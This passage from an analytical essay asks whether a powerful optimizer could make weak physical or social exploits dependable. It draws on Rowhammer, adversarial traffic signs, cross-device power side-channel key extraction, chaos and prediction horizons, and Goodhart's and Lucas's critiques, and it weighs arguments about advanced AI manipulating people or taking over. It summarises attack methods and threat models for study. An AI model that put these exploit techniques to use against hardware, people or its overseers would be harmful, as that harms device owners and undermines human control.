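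The larger factor that comes with a lower physical error rate greatly reduces the redundancy needed. If each machine could grow with its factor unchanged until it made fewer than one error in ten billion cycles, Google's 2024 code would need distance 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit, while Quantinuum's would need distance 17 and about 430.

The physical error rate also has to stay low, but the settings that control the qubits drift out of tune, so engineers normally stop the computation to recalibrate. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), Google's researchers instead trained a learning program on the machine's error signals. The program made small changes to more than a thousand control settings and moved them in the direction that led to fewer detected errors. It reduced logical errors by about 20% on a chip that experts had already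 tuned. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the program kept the error rate 2.4 times as steady as fixed settings did, or 3.5 times when they also adjusted the decoder. It fell behind briefly when the drift was too fast. The program also has to try some settings that are worse than the current best, which would matter more in a long computation than in these short, repeated runs.

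### Errors with a common cause

The formula for error correction, like averaging, assumes that errors are independent, and Google's researchers found where that assumption fails. For the 2024 paper, they ran a simpler code with a distance of up to 29 for 20 billion cycles. The error rate levelled off at about one in ten billion, when it should have become too small to measure. It levelled off because roughly once an hour something disturbed about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the researchers did not know what it was.

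An earlier chip had reached such a floor at one error per million cycles, caused by high-energy impacts every ten seconds or so. Changing the design of the chip's junctions largely solved that problem and made errors rare enough for the hourly bursts to become visible.

In November 2026, *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* reported another shared cause of errors on Google's newer chip. Heat occasionally pushed a qubit into an energy state that the usual clean-up step was not designed to clear, and the qubit then spoiled one measurement after another. Google's researchers changed the circuit and reduced errors a hundredfold in a 60-cycle test, leaving bursts from ionizing radiation as the limit.

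In these cases the researchers could not reduce the error rate below a certain level by adding redundancy, but they could lower that level once they understood its cause. Making errors independent took years of physics and engineering.

The results so far are also better for storing information than for computing with it. In Quantinuum's experiment, operations between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000 at the largest distance tested. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) quotes Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, as saying it remains to be seen whether errors stay as rare in more complex operations. IBM (2026) says it ran 70 logical qubits with effective error rates a tenth of the physical ones, but its demonstrations have included fewer than 500 of the operations that are hardest to protect. The US Department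 of Energy's target for late 2028 is 100,000 such operations on 100 logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026).

### Which of these needs a stronger optimizer can meet

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging and coding | Many repeated trials | Time | Errors share a cause |
| Per-instance calibration | Access to the device and a way to score it | Trial runs on every device | The controls lose their effect, or conditions change too fast |
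| Feedback | Sensing and response faster than deviations grow | Constant effort, and often a narrower operating range | The response comes too late |
| Modelling | An accurate model of the effect | Analysis, and sometimes a slower route | The model leaves out something important |
| Isolation with correction | Control of the environment and many spare parts | Equipment | One event hits many parts at once |

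A model should be the easiest requirement for a stronger optimizer to meet, at least where the physics is known. Belbruno and Miller used known physics to send Hiten to the Moon. They included the Sun's gravity in their calculation and searched for routes that used it. More computing power and better search make this kind of work easier. If the effect is unknown, the optimizer must first measure it, which requires access to a device.

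A stronger optimizer can also succeed with fewer trials. In the example with the 1% signal, better coding cuts the readings per bit from 90,000 to closer to 13,900. No code can go below 13,900 while keeping errors rare, because Shannon's limit applies to all of them. Similarly, a good model of a chip might let an optimizer find the right settings after a few measurements instead of 10,000 trial circuits, though it would still have to make those measurements on that chip.

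Fast sensing depends mostly on hardware and distance. A radio signal took about four and a half minutes to cross the 80 million km to Kepler, and planning can't shorten that delay. An optimizer could avoid the delay by putting the controller on board, as spacecraft designers do, but only if it can influence what goes on board.

Intelligence by itself helps least with controlling the environment. A better design may need less shielding, but somebody still has to build and power the refrigerator. An optimizer that needs to isolate a solution but doesn't control its surroundings would have to gain that control or choose another method.

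These needs can partly replace one another, so an optimizer that lacks one resource may still succeed. GRAIL's corrections made up for small errors in its planned route, and a stored set of circuits can replace a search on a hot chip. The hardest case is exploiting an effect nobody has modelled, on an unfamiliar device, in a single attempt, because that rules out planning, calibration and repetition.

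Even where a weak coupling can be made dependable, doing so has to be worth the effort. The Hiten team had too little propellant for the ordinary solution and the K2 team had too few working reaction wheels, so both turned to a weak effect. GRAIL's planners could have used the ordinary solution but chose to use the Sun's gravity because it saved fuel and made the launch date more flexible. In Thompson and Layzell's later experiment, the search could use a clock without penalty, and it did. An optimizer under robustness pressure has more reason to make an exploit dependable when the in-domain solution is missing or needs many resources than when it needs few.

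## Hardware and sensor attacks that began as unreliable

Encryption hardware is built to keep its key secret, so anyone who wants to steal the key has no in-domain way to get it. This gives attackers a strong reason to make an exploit dependable, and manufacturers have a strong reason to stop them. The history of computer security therefore shows what happens to fragile physical exploits when skilled people spend years improving them while others work on defences.

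### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell about every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer works because opening one row of cells makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. A single opening has no noticeable effect, but a hundred thousand or more before the next refresh can drain a cell far enough to flip its bit. A program can use this to change memory it has no permission to write to.

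*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the 2014 study that first documented the effect. In that study, researchers opened each row of 129 memory modules every 55 nanoseconds for a full refresh interval, or over a million times. Errors appeared in 110 modules, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive rows, it took only 139,000 openings to cause an error.

The effect was surprisingly steady for such a weak coupling. Over 70% of the affected cells failed in all ten repeats of the test. The number of errors differed by less than 15% between 30, 50 and 70 °C, whereas Thompson's tone discriminator began to make mistakes after a change of about ten degrees. The vulnerable cells are in different places on every chip, so an attacker has to calibrate for each one, but the calibration stays useful because most of those cells fail repeatedly.

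Within five years, researchers had used Rowhammer to take control of personal computers, cloud servers and phones, sometimes from a web page or over a network. Manufacturers first responded by doubling the refresh rate, which was not enough. Some memory also has error correction, but Kim and colleagues had found up to four errors in one small block of data, more than simple codes can repair.

They proposed a defence that doesn't need to detect an attack. Whenever a row closes, the memory refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability $p$. If it takes $N$ openings to flip a bit, the chance that a given neighbour gets no extra refresh in that time is

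$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)^N$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 100{,}000$, this is about 2 in $10^{22}$ per refresh interval. An attacker who hammered continuously would cause one error in about ten trillion years, which matches the rate Kim and colleagues give. Programs ran 0.2% slower on average.

Manufacturers advertised the next generation of memory, DDR4, as free of Rowhammer. They promised that it would have Target Row Refresh, a name for several undisclosed schemes that refresh the neighbours of rows under attack. Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, tested 42 DDR4 modules, and at first none of the known attacks flipped a single bit. They then worked out roughly how the protection behaved and wrote a program to search for new access patterns. It found patterns that flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, from all three major manufacturers, and on 5 of 13 phones. Someone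 who had stopped after the first tests would have concluded that Rowhammer was too brittle to survive a change of hardware.

The search found no pattern that worked on the other 29 modules, but one may still exist. Kim and colleagues estimated that a test thorough enough to reveal every such error could take days or weeks.

The coupling had also become stronger, which can make a defence designed around its earlier strength fail without any new idea from the attacker. When Frigo and colleagues switched the protection off, bits flipped after as few as 45,000 openings. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that packing more memory into a chip makes the cells smaller and closer together, and so easier to disturb. By the formula above, random refreshing with $p = 0.001$ would allow about one error in 12 years of continuous hammering at 45,000 openings. Raising $p$ to 0.003 would more than restore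 the original margin, but someone would first have to notice that it was gone.

According to *GPUHammer* (2025), a follow-up, SMASH (2021), made bit flips on protected memory more likely by exploiting the protection's predictable timing, and ZenHammer (2024) showed that similar attacks work on some DDR5, the generation after DDR4. GPUHammer is the first study of the effect in the memory of graphics processors, which nobody had examined because there were no open tools for testing it. More attacks followed in 2026. *HammerSim* (2026) cites one that starts from a graphics processor and reaches other components, and *GPUThor* (2026) describes one on graphics processors with error correction.

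In the laboratory, defenders blocked the known attacks several times, and researchers found new ones that worked on some of the protected hardware. No attack is known outside academia. One reason is that criminals have easier methods, but the defences may also have helped, even though they are incomplete. An attacker would have to search for a pattern on each module and might find one on only 13 of 42.

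### Altered signs and printed objects

The first adversarial examples were digital images with pixel changes that people barely notice. On a real street, a camera sees an object from changing distances and angles, and in 2017 there was good evidence that this made the attack harmless.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, altered photos of stop signs so that a standard object detector would miss the sign, then printed the photos and photographed the prints. With one method of alteration, the detector found the sign in 29% of altered prints from half a metre away, compared with 65% of unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the alteration had almost no effect at that distance. The detector also rarely misclassified altered signs filmed from a car driving towards them. They argued that even if a car misread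 the sign at one distance, a majority vote over many video frames would correct the mistake.

But the methods Lu and colleagues tested had optimized each alteration for a single digital image, so they hadn't selected for patterns that work at several distances. The choice of pattern already seemed to matter when they attacked a different network, which classified signs. One method worked better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre, probably because its patterns were coarser. They left open whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might be a curiosity.

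Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) answered in the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method puts the changes in viewing conditions into the search. Let $x$ be the original object's surface pattern, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $t$ a random change of viewpoint, lighting and so on. The search maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert t(x') - t(x) \rVert\right]$$

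The first term rewards the wrong answer on average over all these changes, so the optimization selects for an exploit that is robust to them. The second term penalizes visible differences from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

Researchers designed a 3D-printed turtle to make an image classifier label it a rifle. Because the printer reproduced colours badly, they included random colour errors in the search for a design. In 100 photos from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it correctly twice. They also designed a baseball to be labelled an espresso, which succeeded in 59 photos, while the classifier recognized the ball in 10. It had recognized unaltered copies of both objects every time.

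Much of the brittleness that Lu and colleagues measured therefore came from the search that produced the examples. In December 2017, three of those four researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which presented physical objects that fooled two standard detectors. The researchers called the existence of such examples surprising and noted that the alterations had to be large. Athalye and colleagues also found that an attack that works in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration, which people are more likely to notice.

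The turtle was better evidence against the objection about angles than against the one about distance. Athalye and colleagues turned it in every direction but varied the simulated camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, while Lu and colleagues had varied theirs by a factor of three. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the classifier, which an attacker would not normally have for the software in a commercial car.

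### The same attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions. Attacks did much worse in later tests on more cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at a security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide signs from detectors. They designed the stickers on two publicly available networks, without special access to the cars' software, and drove four recent car models past the altered signs.

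Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked all three times in the other two, which both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers' tests on networks the attackers had no access to. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle.

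Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty, since an attack that works 40% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in 16. The tests also took place on a sunny rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour, so they provide little evidence of how the two successful attacks would perform in rain or at normal speed.

Wang and colleagues suggest one reason for the low success rate. In three of the four models, once the car had detected a sign, it remembered the sign until it had driven past, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack works at each with independent probability $q$, it succeeds with probability

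$$q^n$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, $q^n$ is only 12%. Successive views of the same sticker are not independent, so the true figure would be higher. By their measure, which accounts for the memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeed at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker has full access to the network.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, this attack succeeds 88% of the time. The memory appears to exist because drivers need the information until they pass the sign, and its effect on security depends on which mistake the attacker wants to cause.

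But memory does not explain the differences between the cars in this experiment. The only model without memory resisted every attack on its stop-sign recognition, while the model that two attacks fooled had it. It is more likely that most of the attacks failed because the cars' own software differs from the public networks. If so, an attacker with access to a particular model's software, or enough time to experiment on one, might do considerably better.

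### Secret keys from power consumption

The power a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is processing. In a profiled attack, the attacker obtains a device identical to the target, records its power consumption while it encrypts with known keys, trains a model to infer the key from the recording, and then applies the model to the target. Models trained on one device often fit its quirks as well as the relationship between power and key, so this attack directly tests whether a physical exploit carries over to other hardware.

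For years, most studies didn't run that test, because they trained and attacked on the same device. In *Mind the Portability* (2020), Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite an earlier attack on wireless keyboards that worked every time on the keyboard used for training but only 28% of the time on another. In their own experiments, the best attack needed over 20 times as many recordings when both the device and the key were new. They traced much of the difficulty to how researchers choose among candidate models. When they allowed for differences between devices in training and validation, the disadvantage disappeared.

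Das, Golder and colleagues, in *X-DeepSCA* (2019), trained a neural network to read one byte of a key from a single recording. The network was right about 80% of the time on a different microcontroller after training on one, and about 99% of the time after training on four. They had only four test devices, and a larger study by the same group, *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (Golder, Das and colleagues, 2019), showed that this result was optimistic. It used 30 devices from two production batches. A network trained on one device was at least 99.99% accurate on that device. The table gives its accuracy on other devices, with and without a preprocessing step that re-expresses each recording in terms of the directions in which recordings vary most.

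| Devices used for training | Average, raw recordings | Worst device, raw recordings | Average, preprocessed | Worst device, preprocessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 3.0% | 90.1% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 4.5% | 96.7% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 8.9% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 8.0% | 99.4% | 89.2% |

Adding training devices raised the attack's average success rate a lot, but without preprocessing the attack still nearly always failed on at least one device. This would have been clear from a worst-case score. With a single training device, preprocessing raised the average almost as much as adding three more devices did, so part of the brittleness came from how the network represented the data.

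The averages also understate the effect of errors, because an attacker needs all 16 bytes of the key. If the other bytes are equally hard and the errors are independent, 62% accuracy per byte recovers the whole key from one recording about once in 2,000 attempts, while 99.4% recovers it about nine times in ten. A seemingly moderate gain in accuracy can therefore make a nearly useless attack dependable. Attackers can also combine several recordings, and Das and colleagues calculate that ten or fewer are enough for 99.9% success.

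Later work made the conditions harder. *EM-X-DL* (2020) used noisy electromagnetic signals instead of power measurements, trained on ten devices and reached about 91.5% accuracy on ten others. *Cross-Device Profiled Side-Channel Attack with Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes adapting a trained model to the target device using recordings for which the attacker doesn't know the key.

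Cao and colleagues also point out that most published studies carry out only proof-of-concept attacks. Golder and colleagues tested microcontrollers running unprotected encryption software on a board that synchronized every recording perfectly. Commercial devices may insert random delays or mix the data with random numbers to obscure the signal. Golder and colleagues shifted recordings at random to imitate delays, and realigning them restored accuracy to at least 98.9% on five devices. Bhasin and colleagues mention a neural network that defeated a real random-delay defence using three recordings.

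These attacks have also worked on products, including a contactless smart card sold to the public. Defences have made the coupling harder to exploit but have not removed it, since every chip that computes draws power. For example, a device that changes its key after each session gives an attacker little time to collect recordings. Certification laboratories also routinely test security products against attackers who have an identical device to train on, so some weak designs should fail before they go on sale.

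### What does not get published

Rowhammer, altered signs and power analysis show that skilled work can turn a brittle exploit into a fairly dependable one, but they don't show how often that happens. They are well known because somebody made them work. A researcher who notices a physical effect in one chip and can't reproduce it on a second usually has nothing to publish, so the published papers might look much the same whether three couplings out of four became dependable or three out of four hundred.

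Researchers do publish failures when they retest an already famous attack, as Wang and colleagues did. Their results suggest that published success rates can be far too high. Bhasin and colleagues found the same problem in studies that used only one device. Both findings favour the argument that these exploits are too brittle to matter.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. An intelligence agency or criminal group with a dependable attack has good reason to hide it, because manufacturers would start working on a countermeasure once they learned of it. Nobody has reported Rowhammer attacks outside academia, but this is therefore only moderate evidence that there have been none.

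## Limits that better optimization does not remove

The researchers who made Rowhammer and power analysis more reliable could practise on their own hardware for as long as they liked, and the physical effects stayed much the same while they worked. An optimizer without these advantages may gain little from greater intelligence. The best argument that such exploits will remain brittle is therefore based more on a lack of opportunities to practise or of stable effects than on the weakness of any coupling.

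### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp any forecast. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error $d$, and errors grow at a rate $k$. After a time $t$ the error is $d\,e^{kt}$. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $D$, the forecast stops being useful at the time $T$ when $d\,e^{kT} = D$. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

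$$T = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{D}{d}$$

Measuring ten times better replaces $d$ with $d/10$. This adds only $\ln(10)/k$, or about $2.3/k$, however good the measurement already was.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. If two balls arrive on parallel paths slightly apart, they hit the curved edge at slightly different angles, and the reflection doubles the difference. By the next disk, the gap between them has grown at least fivefold, so the growth rate $k$ is at least $\ln 5$, or 1.6 per bounce. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, extends this to about twelve.

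Heninger holds that quantum uncertainty rules out precision finer than the size of an atom. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow perhaps ten million times more precision, but this hardly weakens his argument, because the extra precision would add only ten predictable bounces.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to any intelligence, however great. Weather forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily, but forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess from the local climate record. More thought would not fix this, because every instrument has finite precision and no model includes every outside influence. In a chaotic system, each weak coupling that a model leaves out adds to the error, so neglected couplings are as much a problem for an optimizer making a long plan as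 they are for its designers.

This counts against one familiar kind of story about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a version in which an AI confined to a conversation says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they see, which sets off a chain of events that no human could understand. Such a remark might well have large consequences, but if errors multiply at every step, the AI can't predict them, so it can't choose the remark to bring about a particular one.

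Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details are not, so an exploit that only has to succeed on average might still work. But in more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, extend the argument to companies and countries. They claim that the number of people involved and the length of time make outcomes about as unpredictable as those of a chaotic system, though not that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Past some horizon, the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra skill at processing information brings diminishing returns. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who later ran large companies had scored about 0.85 standard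 deviations above average and future doctors 1.2 above. This is weak support, since companies choose leaders for other qualities too, and differences between people may be a poor guide to the effects of a much larger gap in ability. A reader also objected that it isn't enough to argue that most long plans fail, because an AI needs only one that works.

The prediction horizon hardly matters for most of the exploits that engineers and attackers have found. Reading a key from a chip's power consumption takes little time, so the attacker doesn't have to predict events a month ahead. In Thompson's tone discriminator, every input pulse reset the circuit, so errors couldn't build up.

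### Steering a chaotic system

An optimizer that can keep intervening relies less on long forecasts, even where errors grow quickly. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* how tiny corrections can hold a chaotic system on a repeating orbit. Such a system typically passes close to infinitely many of these orbits, but they are all unstable, so it soon drifts away from each. The controller picks a useful orbit, waits for the system to come near it, and then makes a small correction on every pass.

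A one-dimensional version shows how the correction works. Let $x_n$ be the distance from the chosen orbit on pass $n$, and $p_n$ a small adjustment to some setting of the system. Near the orbit,

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda x_n + b\,p_n$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 1 in size, so deviations grow if nobody intervenes, and $b$ measures how strongly the adjustment acts. Setting $p_n = -\lambda x_n/b$ makes the next deviation zero. If the largest possible adjustment is $p_{\max}$, this works only when $x_n$ is no larger than $|b|\,p_{\max}/|\lambda|$. Otherwise the controller has to wait.

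The method doesn't require equations for the system, because the controller can estimate $\lambda$ and $b$ by watching the system. By the end of 1990, experimenters had used the method on a physical system and switched between two orbits at will. Weaker corrections mean a longer wait. In Ott and colleagues' numerical example, making the largest adjustment ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer, according to their formula. Noise also occasionally knocks the system out of reach and the wait starts again. If this happens often, the method is useless. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) described a way to shorten the wait by steering the system quickly towards a target, again with small corrections.

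Mission controllers did something similar with ISEE-3, a solar wind spacecraft with little fuel left for a journey to a comet. According to daviddarling.info's *International Cometary Explorer*, it was the first spacecraft to travel by chaotic control, starting with 15 small engine burns in 1982. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* reports a total of 37 manoeuvres and five flybys of the Moon. The controllers exploited the sensitivity of the spacecraft's path, but also had to keep tracking the spacecraft and correcting its course.

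Control of this kind applies when a controller can keep measuring the system on every pass and correcting it before the deviation becomes too large to correct. In Heninger's pinball game, a device that sensed the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudged it after every bounce could keep it within about half a millimetre of its intended path, provided the nudges were accurate. It would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. For systems that move faster than the controller can respond, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance. But the measurement error also grows during those cycles, so the controller needs better measurements.

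Chaos therefore blocks an exploit that acts once and relies on a precise result far beyond the prediction horizon, but it only makes success harder for one that can keep sensing and acting. This is true whether or not the solution is in-domain, so a government's ten-year economic plan is subject to the same horizon as a hidden scheme of the same length.

Both kinds of solution can also avoid chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, instead of letting it bounce among the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that an AI could avoid unpredictable systems or alter them. In most engineered domains, designers have already removed much of the chaos, which gives an in-domain solution an initial advantage.

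AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics in humans at every scale, from molecules to societies. Heninger and Johnson argue that unpredictable people would be harder to manipulate. This seems right for a single message that has to change somebody's behavior a year later, but less so for a conversation. Swindlers don't need to predict a whole conversation, because they can adjust to each reply.

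### Couplings that change once someone uses them

Many couplings in society exist only because people behave in a certain way. For example, a company's accounts affect its share price because traders read them and act on them. Unlike the electrical properties of a chip, such a coupling can change because someone starts using it.

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, noticed this in monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation by limiting the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and incomes had broken down, usually worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will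 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

Goodhart was half joking when he said this, and he based it on limited observation during a period that included an oil shock. Luck could also explain part of the breakdown, because the steadiest of several relationships has probably benefited from chance. But if luck were the only cause, the chosen measure would have fallen back only to the level of the others, and Goodhart saw it do worse than they did.

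Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a theoretical reason for such failures. Economists at the time described the economy with an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ stands for policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarizes how people make decisions, and people decide partly by what they expect policy to be. A new policy therefore changes $\theta$ too.

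One of his examples is consumer spending. In a model that he takes from Milton Friedman, people spend a fraction $q$ of the income they regard as permanent and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. A statistician who sees only total income will find that an extra dollar goes with extra spending of

$$q\,\frac{V_P}{V_P + V_T}$$

where $V_P$ and $V_T$ are the variances of permanent and temporary income. With $q = 0.9$ and $V_P$ four times $V_T$, this is 72 cents. A government might conclude that a one-off payment of \$100 will raise spending by \$72. But if people know the payment is temporary, they will spend very little of it. If such payments become common enough to make $V_T$ as large as $V_P$, the measured figure itself drops to 45 cents.

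Patterns that predict stock returns tend to become less profitable after researchers publish them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics of companies, such as size or recent share-price gains, that published studies had linked to later returns. For most characteristics, they calculated the profit from buying the most promising fifth of stocks and betting against the least promising fifth. The profit averaged 0.58% a month in the periods the original studies covered. It was 26% lower after those periods but before publication, and 58% lower after publication.

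McLean and Pontiff conclude that chance in the original data accounts for at most 26 percentage points of the decline in returns, and that traders who learned of the patterns account for at least the other 32. The decline was larger where trading was cheap, which fits this explanation. The patterns still kept an average of 42% of their original returns after publication, over a period that averaged 13 years.

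Publication may not have caused the decay, though. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared published patterns with patterns that a program had picked from 29,000 accounting ratios purely for their statistical significance. After the original sample periods, the published patterns kept 53% of their returns and the mined ones kept 51%. Traders may have found many of the mined patterns themselves, since the program turned up the same themes as academic research, sometimes decades earlier.

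The timing suggests that chance was not the main cause either. Chen and colleagues also looked at the kinds of ratio that had best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. On average, these earned no less from 1981 to 2004 than before, but after 2004 they earned only 40% of what they had before 1981. A lucky pattern would have faded as soon as the original sample ended. Other economists attribute the later decline to the internet and to traders learning from published research.

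When people adapt to an exploit, they usually shorten its life or reduce its value instead of blocking it from the start. The evidence also comes from in-domain solutions, since monetary targets were official policy and trading on public accounts is an intended use of a stock market. An exploit faces the same adaptation plus deliberate countermeasures like those hardware makers introduced. Some in-domain solutions face neither, because the people they affect have no reason to change their behavior.

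### What continual refitting costs

An optimizer could respond by re-estimating the coupling whenever it changes. Lucas thought economic forecasters already did this, since they often re-estimated their equations and adjusted them after recent errors. This gave them good short-term forecasts. But he argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effect of a new policy, because their methods tracked the drift in $\theta$ without explaining it.

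Suppose a freshly fitted exploit earns $r$ a month, its earnings decline at a rate $\delta$, and each refit costs $c$. If the optimizer refits every $\tau$ months and earnings decline only a little in between, its average profit per month is about

$$r - \frac{r\delta\tau}{2} - \frac{c}{\tau}$$

The second term is the loss from using an old fit, and the third is the cost of replacing it. The profit is highest when $\tau = \sqrt{2c/(r\delta)}$. With earnings of 100 a month, a decline of 10% a month and a cost of 20 per refit, the optimizer should refit every two months and will keep about 80 of the 100. If people adapt four times as fast, it should refit every month and will keep about 60. Refitting is not worthwhile once $c$ exceeds $r/\delta$, the most a single fit can earn.

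A better optimizer can reduce $c$, but it may not be able to get data faster. The original studies in McLean and Pontiff's collection used 27 years of returns on average, because the patterns were weak compared with the noise in share prices. If people change their behavior every two years, nobody can collect 27 years of data on how they behave now. An optimizer could combine many patterns or use faster measurements where they exist, but it can't average out the noise by collecting data for longer.

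Refitting is also limited because it uses data on how people behaved before the optimizer's next move, while the optimizer needs to predict how they will respond to that move. As Lucas argued, this requires a model of how people make decisions. A more intelligent optimizer might build a much better model, so this limit is less firm than the limit on data. The model would still have to account for people who learn about the optimizer's strategy and adjust to it.

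### Only one attempt

Testing, calibration and refitting all need attempts that can fail without ruining the plan. Some exploits don't allow such attempts, because the optimizer gets only one try on an unfamiliar system, with no copy to practise on and no chance to correct course partway through.

If a safe's dials click at the right settings, a thief can find the combination one dial at a time. But if an alarm goes off at the first wrong setting, the thief can't learn from the clicks, and the chance of opening the safe is one in a hundred billion billion, even though the coupling between the settings and the clicks is as strong as before.

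Barak and Edelman also point out that a program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is rarely possible outside a game. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of finishing and learning from the result shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a 5% risk per step, about one attempt in 170 gets through a hundred steps.

A few successes would not establish dependability either. If an exploit works in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

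$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. Ten successes in a row leave room for a failure rate of 26%, and it takes about 300 to bring this down to 1%. An optimizer that needs a 99% reliable exploit and has no trials must get its confidence from knowledge of the mechanism.

The clearest advantage of in-domain solutions is that they can draw on established tests and guarantees. Barak and Edelman note that engineers can test the stability of a bridge design before anyone builds it, using established measures of how much load it will bear. Likewise, a designer who stays within a chip maker's guarantee benefits from thousands of trials. An exploit usually relies on behavior that has no such record. For example, nobody tests or guarantees the stray capacitance that Thompson's circuit probably used.

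The advantage is smaller where the physics is well known, as it was for Hiten's route to the Moon, or where the attacker can buy an identical device. It also shrinks if the optimizer can split one large gamble into small probes that do no damage when they fail, although each probe may alert someone. An unprecedented in-domain project may also have no record to rely on. But for an unmodelled effect with no practice and no feedback, the limit is almost complete, and the exploit may still work only by luck.

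### Channels that carry nothing usable

Some couplings have nothing to offer even an optimizer with unlimited attempts. Let $X$ be a secret, $Y$ what a sensor records, and $Z$ anything that someone calculates from the recording. Information theory guarantees that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. If the recording contains nothing about the secret, no analysis can extract it. A better sensor or a different channel might help, but a cleverer reading of the same data will not.

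The one-time pad, a method of encryption, shows that such a limit can apply to the in-domain route. The sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and uses the key only once. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the same encrypted text, and all keys are equally likely. The text therefore gives an eavesdropper no reason to favor one message over another. But this proof covers only the text, and the encrypting machine's power use may vary with the key, so the only way to recover the message may be outside the intended domain.

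A channel can also carry information too slowly to be useful. If an attacker reads a signal a million times a second, and the signal's amplitude is one millionth of the noise's, Shannon's formula for channel capacity limits the leak to about 0.06 bits a day. If the device replaces its 256-bit key every day, the attacker learns less than a tenth of one bit of each key. A better sensor or a closer position might raise the limit, but better analysis alone can't exceed it.

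It is hard to be sure that one part of a system can't affect another. Some cells in Thompson's circuit affected its output even though a wiring diagram would have shown them as unconnected. Limits that follow directly from physics are safer to rely on. For example, nothing that an optimizer or a spacecraft's operators do on Earth can affect the spacecraft in less than an hour if it is one light-hour away.

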